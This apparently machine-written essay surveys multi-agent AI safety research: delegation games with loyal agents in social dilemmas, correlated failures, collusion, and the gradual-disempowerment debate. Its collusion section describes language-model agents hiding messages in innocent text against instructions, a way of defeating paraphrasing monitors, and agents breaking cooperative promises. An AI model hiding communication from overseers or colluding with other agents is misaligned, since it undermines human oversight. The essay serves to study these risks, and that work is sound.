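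Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other car does, so both take it and get stuck in traffic. The passengers receive a total of 5 out of a possible 10, partly because the first passenger would rather see the beach, while the first car's objective favours the autobahn. Sourbut and colleagues call this a control problem, because an agent does not act as its principal would like. There is also a cooperation problem, because by their own objectives the cars would score a total of 8 instead of 6 if they took different roads.

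Either problem can come from alignment or from capabilities. A car may take the wrong road because its objective differs from its passenger's, or because it cannot work out which road is best. Two cars may cause a jam because their objectives conflict, or because they cannot plan and communicate well enough to avoid one.

Sourbut and colleagues use "control" to mean something closer to the result of successful instruction in ARCHES. Their usage differs from Critch and Krueger's because nobody in a delegation game can shut down a machine.

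### The four measures

Doubling all of a player's payoffs, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the player's preferences. Before comparing two players, Sourbut and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from each player's payoffs and divide by their overall size, *m*. Two players then have the same rescaled payoffs exactly when they have the same preferences.

The measures of joint performance also need a baseline. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no agent could gain by changing only its own action. Let *w*⋆ be the highest average payoff the agents could reach, *w*₀ the average in their worst Nash equilibrium, and *w*ₑ the lowest average they might reach if each also made mistakes of its usual size.

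| Measure | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | IAᵢ = 1 − ½‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖, using rescaled payoffs | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical) |
| Individual capability | ICᵢ = 1 − εᵢ | How much of the payoff range open to it an agent captures, given what the others do; εᵢ is the share it misses |
| Collective alignment | CA = 1 − Σ(mᵢ/M)‖μ − uᵢ‖, where M is the sum of all mᵢ | How close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent, μ, that pursues the good of the whole group |
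| Collective capability | CC = δ if the agents reach at least wₑ + δ(w⋆ − w₀) | How much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents secure |

Sourbut and colleagues designed the measures to be independent. They prove that, with any three held fixed, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value from 0 to 1. Alignment is a property of the game, while capability describes how the agents play it. The measure of collective capability applies however the agents cooperate, whether through contracts, conversation or shared customs.

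### Loyal agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two fishing companies each let an AI agent decide how much to catch. Each company earns 3 if both agents hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, its company earns 4 and the other earns nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which Critch and Krueger used in their discussion of human-compatible equilibria.

Suppose also that each agent has exactly its company's preferences and never makes a mistake. Overfishing earns a company 4 instead of 3 if the other agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent also overfishes. Both agents therefore overfish, and the companies earn a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would have earned if both agents had held back. Each company's control of its agent is perfect, so the whole loss comes from the agents' failure to cooperate.

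Changing one assumption at a time separates the causes.

| What changes | First agent, second agent | Companies' earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | overfish, overfish | 1, 1 | 2 |
| The agents can make a binding agreement | hold back, hold back | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Both companies come to care only about their combined earnings | hold back, hold back | 3, 3 | 6 |
| The first agent has the opposite of its company's preferences | hold back, overfish | 0, 4 | 4 |
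| The first agent is loyal but always picks the worse move | hold back, overfish | 0, 4 | 4 |

A binding agreement raises collective capability, and a shared goal raises collective alignment. Either one solves the cooperation problem without changing how well the agents serve their companies. An opposed or incompetent agent creates a control problem. When the first agent's preferences are the opposite of its company's, the two agents together are already doing as well as they can by their own objectives. An agreement between them would therefore not help the first company, which needs a different agent.

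Both control failures leave the companies with a larger total than perfect loyalty did, although the first company ends up worse off. The total would be higher still, at 6, if each agent pursued the companies' combined earnings instead of its own company's, because both agents would then hold back. Yet each agent would score only about 0.47 for individual alignment, using the scaling from the paper's experiments. A high score therefore means that an agent is loyal to its own principal, and such loyalty can leave all the principals worse off.

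The example also shows that the measure of individual capability makes sense only for agents acting alone. If two agents keep an agreement to hold back, each accepts a payoff of 3 when it could have had 4. Because 3 is the lower of the two payoffs available to each agent, the definition would give both a capability of zero. Sourbut and colleagues do use observations of agents acting alone when they estimate capability.

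Sourbut and colleagues also construct a harsher version of the dilemma, in which the payoff for mutual cooperation is almost as good as the best possible and the payoff for mutual defection is almost as bad as the worst. This lets them bring the loss as close as they like to the whole range of possible payoffs, even with perfect control. The result proves that serving each principal well cannot guarantee a good outcome for the principals together, but it does not show how often real situations have this structure.

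Agents with similar goals can also fail together. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two travellers each claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Each has a reason to undercut the other slightly, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. As the number of possible claims grows, the bonus becomes trivial compared with what both could gain from high claims. Their preferences therefore become almost identical, yet the equilibrium still leaves them with almost nothing.

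### How much the principals can lose

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' average loss, which is the gap between the best average payoff they could have had, *ŵ*⋆, and the one they get, *ŵ*:

ŵ⋆ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r⋆[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(w⋆ − w₀)] + R

Here *n* is the number of principals, *m̂ᵢ* is the size of a principal's payoffs, and *K* is a constant that depends on how one measures size. The limit has four parts:

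- Poor individual alignment, which counts for more when a principal has more at stake.
- The agents' individual mistakes, *w*₀ − *w*ₑ.
- The gains from cooperation that the agents fail to secure. The factor *r*⋆ converts these and the agents' mistakes into the principals' units.
- A remainder, *R*, for agents that give the principals' interests different relative weights from those the principals' own payoffs imply.

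In the fishing game, the alignment part is zero because the agents are loyal, and the part for mistakes is zero because they make none. Collective capability is also zero, so the agents miss the entire gain from cooperation, which is 3 − 1 = 2 per company. The companies' and agents' payoffs are identical, so *r*⋆ is 1 and *R* is zero. The limit is therefore 2, which equals each company's loss.

Collective alignment has its own formula because it affects how good the best available outcome is. In the fishing game, each company would ideally earn 4, but they cannot both earn that much, and the best average is 3. The formula limits the gap between the ideal and the best average to (*K*Σ*mᵢ*/*n*)(1 − CA). With the same scaling as before, CA is about 0.11 and the limit is about 2.8. The actual gap is 1, so the formula is correct but not very informative in this case.

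Even perfect scores do not guarantee the highest total for the principals. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by ten does not make it less loyal, but it gives that agent ten times the weight when the agents maximise their combined score. Perfectly loyal, capable and cooperative agents will reach an outcome in which no principal could do better without another doing worse, but which principal benefits most depends on how the agents' payoffs are scaled. In the car example, the cars score 8 together whichever of them takes the beachfront, but their passengers receive a total of either 6 or 10.

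Small mistakes by individual agents can also have large effects. For any size of mistake, however small, Sourbut and colleagues can construct a game in which flawless agents reach the ideal result but agents making mistakes of that size end up near the worst. They point out that in many other games such mistakes do less damage.

### What the simulations add

Sourbut and colleagues tested the formulas on randomly generated games. They set three measures to 0.9, varied the fourth, and generated 25 games at each step, with about ten possible outcomes per game. The principals' average payoff rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, and Sourbut and colleagues attributed this to the ease of coordinating in small games. They also ran games with up to 1,000 outcomes and fixed the other measures at values from 0 to 1. The general pattern held, but the theoretical limits became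 less precise in larger games and when the other measures were low.

They also tried to estimate the measures from observed behaviour, using 100 random games with 10 to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. If an agent always performs at the same level, an observer may never see the better results it missed. Watching agents together also does not show how each would do alone.

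In another 100,000 simulated games, they varied the ratio of each agent's payoff scale to its principal's. When these ratios differed from one another, some principals lost out even though the agents were loyal and their own combined score was good.

The simulations add to the theorem, which puts an upper limit on losses but does not imply that the average payoff rises with each measure. But they contain no language models, vehicles or people, and their payoffs are random, unlike those in real conflicts of interest. Fishing companies, for example, face a dilemma because of how fish reproduce and how markets pay for them. Finding out whether loyalty usually helps everyone in such a setting would take empirical evidence that random games cannot provide.

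### What a delegation game leaves out

Delegation games are a special case of multi/multi delegation in which every principal has exactly one agent. With only one principal, the game becomes single/single delegation and the cooperation problem disappears. The other two kinds of delegation in ARCHES, single/multi and multi/single, do not fit this one-to-one pairing. A modeller could represent a warehouse firm with several robots as several principals with identical preferences, but there is no equally simple way to represent flat owners who share one heating system. Sourbut and colleagues suggest other pairings of principals and agents for future work.

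A principal can be an institution, but only if it has a single set of preferences. A laboratory whose founders disagree about a successful system, as in the multiplicity thesis, would count as several principals with one agent, which the model excludes.

People who are not principals do not count towards the cooperation score. If two shops let AI agents set their prices and the agents agree to raise them, both shops do well and the agents score highly. The customers pay more, but this does not affect the score unless the modeller gives them agents too.

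Principals also cannot act once they have delegated, so a board in a delegation game could not respond to a warning from its loyal automated chief executive. The fishing example supports Critch's claim that loyal systems can harm all their owners, but its assumptions rule out the remedy his critic proposed in the 2021 dispute. The example applies best where agents act faster than people can follow, or where the owners have stopped paying attention.

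Other researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. In *ALIGN* (2026), one principal delegates to several language-model agents, which is single/multi delegation. Each agent generates several candidate answers and submits one. For any procedure with one agent, some procedure with several agents serves the principal at least as well in equilibrium, even with the same total number of candidate answers. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agents' preferences are not opposed to the principal's.

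*When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) concerns principals who may lie to their own agents. For instance, a user whose bidding agent always bids too low might exaggerate how much she wants an item. Her possible gain depends on the best action that a false report could make the agent take, which may be worse than the best action overall. In 60,000 random games, the average gap between the agent's action and the best action a report could produce was 1.17, while the average gap to the best action overall was 1.64. A delegation game cannot represent such lies, because it takes the agent's preferences as given and leaves out how the principal conveyed them.

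### The multi-agent section of the language-model agenda

Anwar and colleagues identify eighteen challenges and pose more than 200 research questions. In the challenge titled "Multi-Agent Safety Is Not Assured by Single-Agent Safety", they start from a basic lesson of game theory, that a decision which would be best for an agent on its own can leave everyone worse off when other agents are also making decisions, as in arms races and the exhaustion of common resources. They conclude that making each agent safe and aligned is not enough, and cite the delegation-games paper in support.

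The agenda then turns to properties of language models that the mathematics had left open. In early 2024, developers trained these models mainly on human text, with limited further training. Anwar and colleagues expected experience with other AI agents to be only a small part of what the models learned from. They could not tell which human tendencies, such as altruism, selfishness or spite, would appear when the models dealt with one another. They also asked how well models could negotiate, understand what others believe, and make commitments others could trust.

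Later work has given partial answers. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (2025) concludes that models will not automatically become skilled at dealing with other agents as they get better at working alone. It also cites a study in which language-model agents broke their promises to cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemma games. In the fishing example, such agents could discuss an agreement and still overfish unless the agreement was binding.

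Anwar and colleagues also question whether decades of research on learning agents will carry over to language models. That research offers remedies for social dilemmas, including contracts, reputation, punishment and payments between agents. But it usually assumes that each agent has an explicit objective, whereas a language model's objective is implicit in what it learned, and the model often shows the same biases as the people who wrote its training text. This makes the remedies harder to apply, because they require a payoff for every outcome, and researchers would have to infer a language model's payoffs from its choices, which may be inconsistent. Anwar and colleagues cite early experiments suggesting that some of the remedies could increase cooperation between language models, and they call for tests of the rest.

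### Correlated failures

Training a large language model is so expensive that many applications use the same model or share parts of one. Anwar and colleagues call this "foundationality" and warn that systems with a common origin may fail in the same way at the same time. Their evidence is that the same jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safety training) worked on several models.

Suppose ten agents each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious error on some task. The chance that all ten fail together is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, if their errors are independent, but 1 per cent if one shared flaw causes all their errors. Testing each agent separately would show the same 1 per cent error rate in both cases.

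The delegation game does not capture this danger well, because in its basic form each agent randomises independently. The danger also does not require a conflict of interest. Ten hospitals with no conflicts between them could each have an aligned system, and all ten systems could misread the same unusual scan.

Agents with a common origin may also find it easier to predict one another and cooperate if they know they are similar. Anwar and colleagues suggest research into making agents more diverse, perhaps by instructing them to adopt different personalities or ethical principles, but they doubt whether this would be enough. Greater diversity could also make cooperation harder.

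This affects a common argument for using several agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a system of many agents has all the weaknesses of its members plus those that arise from their interaction, but adds that a vote among several agents can correct one agent's error. Voting works to the extent that the agents' errors are independent, since ten copies with the same flaw would agree on the wrong answer.

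Anwar and colleagues add that copies of a successful system may be numerous but have nearly identical faults, a consequence the multiplicity thesis omits. For this they cite other work on how shared models make outputs more uniform.

### Emergent abilities and collusion

A group of agents may also be able to do things that none of its members can do alone. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simpler agents learned to use tools or barter by interacting with one another. New abilities can be dangerous in themselves, and they make it harder to establish in advance that a system is safe, because tests of individual agents would not reveal them.

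The agenda proposed theoretical work on how to tell when a collection of language models is acting as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a framework for that question and for identifying the goal such a group appears to pursue. One proposed application is debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. Debate relies on the two systems being opponents, so it could fail if they were in effect pursuing a common goal. The question also complicates how ARCHES counts systems, because it separates them by how much they communicate, and two systems that communicate little might still behave as one.

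In collusion, unlike the failure in the fishing game, the agents cooperate and other people suffer for it. By 2024, researchers had already observed collusion between fairly simple pricing programs, both in real markets and in experiments. The evidence for language models was newer. Anwar and colleagues describe a study led by their co-author Sumeet Motwani in which agents hid messages in innocent-looking text, a technique called steganography, even in some settings where the researchers had told them not to. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the agents need not intend to deceive anyone. If hidden communication helps agents score better on a badly specified task, training alone may produce it.

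One possible defence is to paraphrase every message before passing it on, which would destroy a code that depends on exact wording. But a more advanced code could survive paraphrasing by using the meaning of the message instead. Anwar and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to prevent hidden communication without limiting how useful the agents are.

Research since then has looked beyond markets. *Colosseum* (2026) studies collusion in groups whose members are supposed to share a goal but some of whom have hidden objectives. This is a natural setting for language-model agents, since a company is more likely to assemble a team of them than to let them compete. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a review of safety tests, goes further than the 2024 agenda and states that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks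 of information between agents. That is too strong as a general rule, because a test that finds a flaw in one model gives useful warning about every agent built on it, though it cannot show how those agents will affect one another.

### The traces of ARCHES

Sourbut and colleagues do not cite ARCHES. They cite a chapter that Critch co-wrote, but as an example of work on one principal and one agent, the narrow focus they want to move beyond. They cite Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the idea of control, and works on cooperation that include a 2020 paper by Allan Dafoe and others on open problems in cooperative AI. They also compare their subject with strategic delegation, a branch of economics that goes back to at least 1985, so the word "delegation" has an obvious source other than ARCHES.

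The opening example is a stronger hint of influence, because it has the same four parties and the same kind of problem as the road-traffic example in ARCHES. However, anyone writing about several AI systems is likely to think of cars on a shared road early on, so the similarity may reflect influence but does not establish it.

Anwar and colleagues cite ARCHES in at least four places:

- In the introduction, it is one of five works that compiled basic problems in AI safety. They write that their agenda "builds on the aforementioned work", but add that language models raise many new problems that those works do not discuss.
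- In the multi-agent section, it is one of four sources for the claim that multi-agent safety will require deliberate effort.
- In the discussion of limitations, they refer readers to it for more speculative dangers, which they chose to leave out.
- In the review of earlier work, they group it with the 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Russell as a discussion of harm to society from capable but misaligned AI.

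The phrase "builds on" is the clearest acknowledgement of ARCHES in either work, but it refers to five publications and doesn't identify a particular idea. The multi-agent section cites ARCHES more specifically, in the same sentence as the delegation-games paper, so at least one person working on the agenda had connected the two by April 2024.

The agenda does not use the 2020 classification. Anwar and colleagues define alignment as a system trying to do what some human intends, and for simplicity they take that human to be the developer. They acknowledge that this leaves out disagreement between developers and other stakeholders. They discuss conflicts between people's values much later, in a part on social questions, while the multi-agent section is in the technical part. Critch and Krueger's classification considered the number of humans and the number of AI systems together. The agenda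 discusses multiple people and multiple AI systems separately, so it has no separate category for several people sharing one system or for several people each with their own.

The agenda covers some of what the delegation game leaves out. It discusses institutions, in the form of regulation and liability, including how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users when agents interact. It also includes people who are not principals, because it defines safety by the risk of unplanned harm to anyone. However, it gives no way to calculate how such harm depends on the number of people and agents involved.

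Six of the agenda's authors, including Hammond, also worked on the 2025 report on multi-agent risks. The two projects probably overlapped. Anwar and colleagues cite section 3.6 of a 2024 work by Hammond and others on new behaviour that emerges from interaction, and section 3.6 of the 2025 report covers emergent agency. If the 2024 work was a draft of that report, Hammond's group was already writing it when the agenda cited it, so the agenda cannot simply have been a step between ARCHES and the group.

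The delegation-games paper is also one of the four sources that Hammond and colleagues cite alongside ARCHES for the claim that aligned agents can still conflict. Unlike ARCHES, it contains a proof that perfectly loyal agents can leave their principals with almost nothing.

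## The gradual disempowerment paper of January 2025

In the delegation game, two fishing companies lost most of what they could have earned even though each had a perfectly loyal agent. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about whole societies, without equations. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system plots to seize power. In their view, making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough to prevent this.

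### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently produce results that suit people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and the systems also need human work and thought in order to run.
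3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

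AI could make an existing fault worse. Suppose a lender earns more when its customers misunderstand the fees. Some human employees will explain the fees anyway, because they dislike misleading people. An AI system trained to raise the lender's income might not. If it didn't, the lender would earn more and its customers would lose more, although nobody had changed the lender's goal.

Most of the argument rests on the idea that people lose influence over systems that no longer depend on them. The argument assumes that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. If people remain necessary somewhere important, they keep some bargaining power there. The step from less influence to none is the hardest to defend, and most of the paper's critics focus on it.

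### Explicit and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate choices, such as voting, while implicit alignment comes from the system's dependence on people. A factory that needs workers has to pay them and cannot let them all fall ill. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it would soon disappear. None of this requires anyone to care about people in general. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

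Explicit alignment partly depends on implicit alignment. A boycott threatens a company only if the boycotters have money to spend, and most people get their money from work. A government finds it harder to ignore an election result when it needs the voters' cooperation afterwards. Once machines replace workers, people can still vote and shop, but their choices have less influence.

Companies would have several reasons to switch to AI systems. Competition pushes them to let these systems make decisions as well as carry out tasks, because the systems may decide faster and predict markets better. A company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face wage laws, safety rules and social contributions that do not apply to machines. If governments and families expect this to continue, they may spend less on education,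 which would make people even less competitive.

Disempowerment could be pleasant at first, because people might grow richer even as their share of the economy and their say in it shrank. Kulveit and colleagues treat this as relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need. David Duvenaud, a co-author, described how relative disempowerment might become absolute in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. People could live in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling in size. Trouble would begin when land, energy or some other basic resource became scarce. The rest of society might then regard a family's acre as a selfish waste, because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seemed more deserving.

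This last stage is much more speculative than the loss of jobs. It requires the machine economy to reach physical limits and whoever governs by then to favor virtual beings over living people.

### A state that lives on taxes from AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that gets most of its money from AI profits would have little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If a tenth of the population stops working and shopping in protest, the state loses about 8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Years later it raises 300 billion, of which 270 billion comes from AI companies and 30 billion from people. The same protest now costs it 3 billion, or 1 per cent. The state could easily afford generous benefits, but it would have lost most of its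 financial reason to respond to its citizens' demands.

The state's reasons for spending money on people would change too. Schools and hospitals would no longer help produce future taxpayers, so they would only cost money. The state would also need fewer people to carry out its orders. Human soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated weapons might remove that risk for the government. The AI companies that provide 90 per cent of the revenue would gain the bargaining power that taxpayers had lost.

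Kulveit and colleagues find a precedent in rentier states, which live on income from oil or other natural resources instead of their people's work. Such governments have less need to bargain with citizens over taxes, and many are autocratic. But Norway, which had built strong institutions before it found oil, stayed democratic as it grew rich. Established democracies might survive the arrival of AI revenue in the same way. However, every oil state still needs human soldiers, officials and engineers. A state that didn't need them would be under even less pressure to treat people well, so the comparison may understate the danger.

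Duvenaud extends the point to the history of democracy. He told Wiblin that Western states have treated their people well for two or three hundred years "because they've needed us". In his account, liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies, not because of moral progress. If he is right, states could stop treating people well once they no longer need them. But many democracies support pensioners and severely disabled people who produce little, which suggests that economic usefulness is not people's only protection. Duvenaud could answer that these groups live among workers who vote for the support and pay for it. No modern state has governed a population in which almost nobody was needed, so there is no example of how one would treat its people.

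### Why the economy, culture and the state may fail to correct one another

People often use one part of society to correct problems in another. For example, when factories employed children, public outrage led governments to restrict the practice. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would still work, because AI would be replacing people in the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

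Suppose voters ask their government to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits on lobbying and advertising against the idea. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on the next campaign. The government needs their taxes and fears falling behind countries that automate faster. People could try to build a cultural movement to defend human work, but AI systems would by then produce much of what the public reads and watches. The state could also use AI to influence opinion, making it harder for people to organise.

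The problem resembles the correlated failures described in the 2024 language-model agenda. If the economy, culture and the state all stop depending on people for the same reason, none of them is well placed to correct the others.

Duvenaud expects elections to become frustrating because every party would promise to keep humans in charge, but competition with other countries would stop them from keeping the promise. He points out that no country held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

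The economic changes caused by AI could also strengthen political efforts to protect people. Mass unemployment would give a pro-human party many new voters, and a state with large revenues from AI could pay for whatever those voters wanted. Kulveit and colleagues show how each of these corrections might fail, but do not estimate how strong they would be. As in the production web, timing matters a great deal, because voters would find it easiest to act early, when companies and states still needed them, but the harm would be least visible then.

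### Earlier versions of the idea

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. He described a society that uses machine learning to pursue whatever it can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, until people lose the ability to steer towards what they care about. He wrote that humanity might go out "with a whimper". *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the 2025 paper as an expansion of his prediction.

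Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano for the view that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A reader in the discussion of the paper objected that Christiano's essay also contains a scenario in which it happens suddenly. In the reader's view, Christiano was mostly arguing against the idea that AI would take its creators by surprise, and sudden disempowerment remained possible once everyone knew that AI was extremely powerful. The slip is a reason not to read too much into the paper's single sentence on ARCHES, because it shows that a survey of related work can summarise even a close predecessor loosely.

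Other earlier writers made different parts of the argument. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in work the paper dates to 2018, studied how AI could affect wages and inequality, and considered a future in which people compete with machines for scarce resources and lose. Their scenario resembles Duvenaud's story of the family on its acre. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that competition among companies and militaries works like natural selection and favours AI systems that gain influence at people's expense. On his account, even reluctant organisations might automate because of this competition.

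In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI wear down a society's political and economic systems until it can no longer absorb a shock, leading to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts this with a decisive catastrophe, caused by an abrupt event such as a takeover. She groups the smaller harms under the acronym MISTER, for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. For example, a society that trusts its news and its government could probably recover from a large cyberattack. If years of manipulation and surveillance had already destroyed that trust, the same attack might start an irreversible collapse.

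Kasirzadeh's catastrophe therefore ends in a breakdown, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen while every institution worked efficiently. In their scenario, a state may collect taxes, keep order and outgrow its neighbours without doing any of this for its people. Kasirzadeh's idea also has a partial precedent in ARCHES, where Critch and Krueger wrote that ethical problems with present-day AI, such as unfairness, could become matters of existential safety if AI gained enough influence over the world. They did not develop this into a scenario of accumulating harm.

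The paper had so many predecessors that its central idea could have developed without ARCHES. Comments by Kulveit, its lead author, point to another possible source. In the online discussion, he said he had similar thoughts before he wrote about what he calls the self-unalignment problem, the difficulty of aligning AI with people whose own values conflict. He also recalled discussing that problem with Christiano "many years ago". Conflicted values are only one part of the paper's argument, but these remarks show that Kulveit had been working on that part by another route.

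Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues presented an eleven-page version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. They gave it a more emphatic title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and reworded the abstract, which still applies "alignment" to societal systems and treats a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe. The lay summary repeats the January summary almost word for word, including the reference to a state funded by AI profits. Neither the new abstract nor the lay summary mentions ARCHES or any other predecessor, which is normal for summaries, so the January survey of related work is still the clearest record of the work the paper drew on.

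### What the paper shares with ARCHES

Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and the 2025 paper, and the two arguments have more in common than the paper's one sentence about ARCHES suggests.

| Question | ARCHES, 2020 | Gradual disempowerment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Can harm occur if each AI system does its own job well? | Yes, because separately designed systems interact | Yes, because societies stop needing people |
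| What drives the process? | Competition among developers and companies | Competition among companies, states and cultures |
| Who is to blame? | In the displacement scenario, no single decision-maker | Nobody in particular |
| What can be aligned? | One AI system with one stakeholder; the meaning is unclear for several | AI systems, and also economies, cultures and states |
| What is the worst outcome? | Human extinction | Permanent loss of influence, which may lead to extinction |
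| How do the authors divide the problem? | By the number of stakeholders and AI systems | By economy, culture and state |
| How do humans stay in charge? | Comprehension, instruction and control | Explicit and implicit alignment |

The closest match to ARCHES, which the paper does not credit, is the idea of losing implicit alignment in the economy. This is almost exactly the loss of trade leverage in Critch and Krueger's displacement scenario. Kulveit and colleagues mainly add to it by applying the same reasoning to culture and the state. Krueger could have brought the idea from ARCHES, but Korinek, Stiglitz and Christiano had written about related dangers before ARCHES appeared, and any of the other authors could have started from that work.

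Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" broadly enough to discuss an economy that serves people badly even though no machine in it is at fault, which the narrower meaning does not allow. But they mostly write about human preferences in general, which leaves open Critch and Krueger's question about people who disagree. For example, a tax that takes from shareholders to pay the unemployed suits some people and annoys others, and a single term for how well the economy serves humans does not distinguish between them.

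Permanent loss of influence is also broader than extinction, harder to recognise, and less widely agreed to be bad. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a summary of the paper, thought disempowerment would be acceptable if a better and smarter system took over. Duvenaud answered a similar point from Wiblin that people living today should decide what happens in the future, including whether to make room for other beings. He thought it would be very strange if a process that disempowered people by accident went on to build a future they would have endorsed.

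The paper does not use the 2020 classification. Kulveit and colleagues do not count stakeholders or AI systems, and their argument is the same whether a company runs one large system or a thousand small ones. They also leave out the division of human abilities into comprehension, instruction and control, although one of their proposed remedies, requiring AI systems or their output to be understandable to people, resembles comprehension. Implicit alignment has no counterpart among the three abilities, since a worker whose employer has to keep her healthy is not instructing or controlling anyone.

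In "Gradual Disempowerment", delegation is still part of the danger when competition forces companies to delegate decisions to AI. It is also a remedy, because Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent individual people faithfully and keep up with faster, automated institutions. If everyone had such a delegate, the result would be the one-to-one form of multi/multi delegation that Sourbut, Hammond and Wood analysed. As in their fishing example, loyal delegates would also need some way to make binding agreements. Duvenaud, however, doubts that governments would let citizens have AI powerful enough to organise an effective protest. He expects governments to keep the most capable systems for themselves.

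### Whether loyal AI systems would be enough

The most influential objection after publication came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He doubted that anything like gradual disempowerment could happen if researchers solved "single-single alignment", so that each AI system did what its user wanted, at little extra cost. He cited two readers' replies to an earlier post that had made a similar claim to the paper's. The replies repeated an argument from the 2021 dispute over the production web, that loyal AI systems would warn their owners and help them avoid disaster. Greenblatt's term comes from the classification in ARCHES. Kulveit and colleagues had dropped that classification, but their readers still needed part of it to state their disagreement.

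Duvenaud called this a good objection and accepted that solving alignment with designers' intentions might be sufficient. He thought people may be fine if loyal AI systems can easily arrange a truce, but worried that they may knowingly walk into the trap if a truce is hard to arrange.

Another of the paper's authors answered that companies, ministries and other organisations, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI, and that these organisations serve people much less well than they appear to. Heads of companies and governments often end up serving their institutions instead of directing them. An AI system could therefore be perfectly loyal to its organisation and still help to disempower people. The 2020 vocabulary is ambiguous on this point. Critch and Krueger allowed a stakeholder to be an institution, so single/single delegation can succeed completely even if no individual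 gets what they want.

Greenblatt replied that shareholders, board members and officials care very much about their own power, so they would ask an AI system how a proposed arrangement would affect them and reject one that left them powerless. He thought ordinary selfishness would be enough for this to work, without cooperation. One of the paper's authors wondered who exactly would be asking. He imagined an assistant that confirms the user is losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help, then declines to say more because advising on how to destabilise a government would be illegal.

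A defender of the paper thought that competition would make even asking for advice too slow. If an AI system can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that waits days for its human managers to think will fall behind. Critch had made nearly the same point in 2021 about boards that stop meeting their automated chief executive. Greenblatt answered that owners could let a loyal system make every decision and still keep the profits, and that what mattered was who got to spend them.

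The defender proposed a simple model with two groups of people, each with a powerful AI system. Group A tells its system to gain as much power as possible within a week. Group B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survived, the defender expected it to be group A, which would no longer have humans in charge. Greenblatt asked why both groups could not survive. He concluded that they disagreed about the alignment tax, the performance that developers give up to keep AI loyal. He expected a one-time loss, while the defender expected a continuing one.

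A yearly loss can leave a group much further behind than a one-time loss. Suppose two groups start out equal and grow at the same rate, except that group B loses 10 per cent of its resources once to make its AI loyal. It will always have 90 per cent as much as group A. If group B instead falls behind by 5 per cent every year, after fifty years it will have less than 8 per cent as much as group A (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). The 10 and 5 per cent figures are invented, and nobody in the discussion had measurements of the real loss or of how it would change over time.

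Greenblatt's case also relies on what Christiano called strategy-stealing, the idea that people with loyal AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI system would use to gain influence, and so keep roughly their present share of it. One participant doubted that people would use this opportunity wisely, because an AI system that gives people what they want won't make them wiser, and some want comfort or confirmation of their beliefs more than good advice. Others answered that the loss of influence would happen only once, since people who took good advice would keep theirs. If only 1 per cent did, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but would not vanish.

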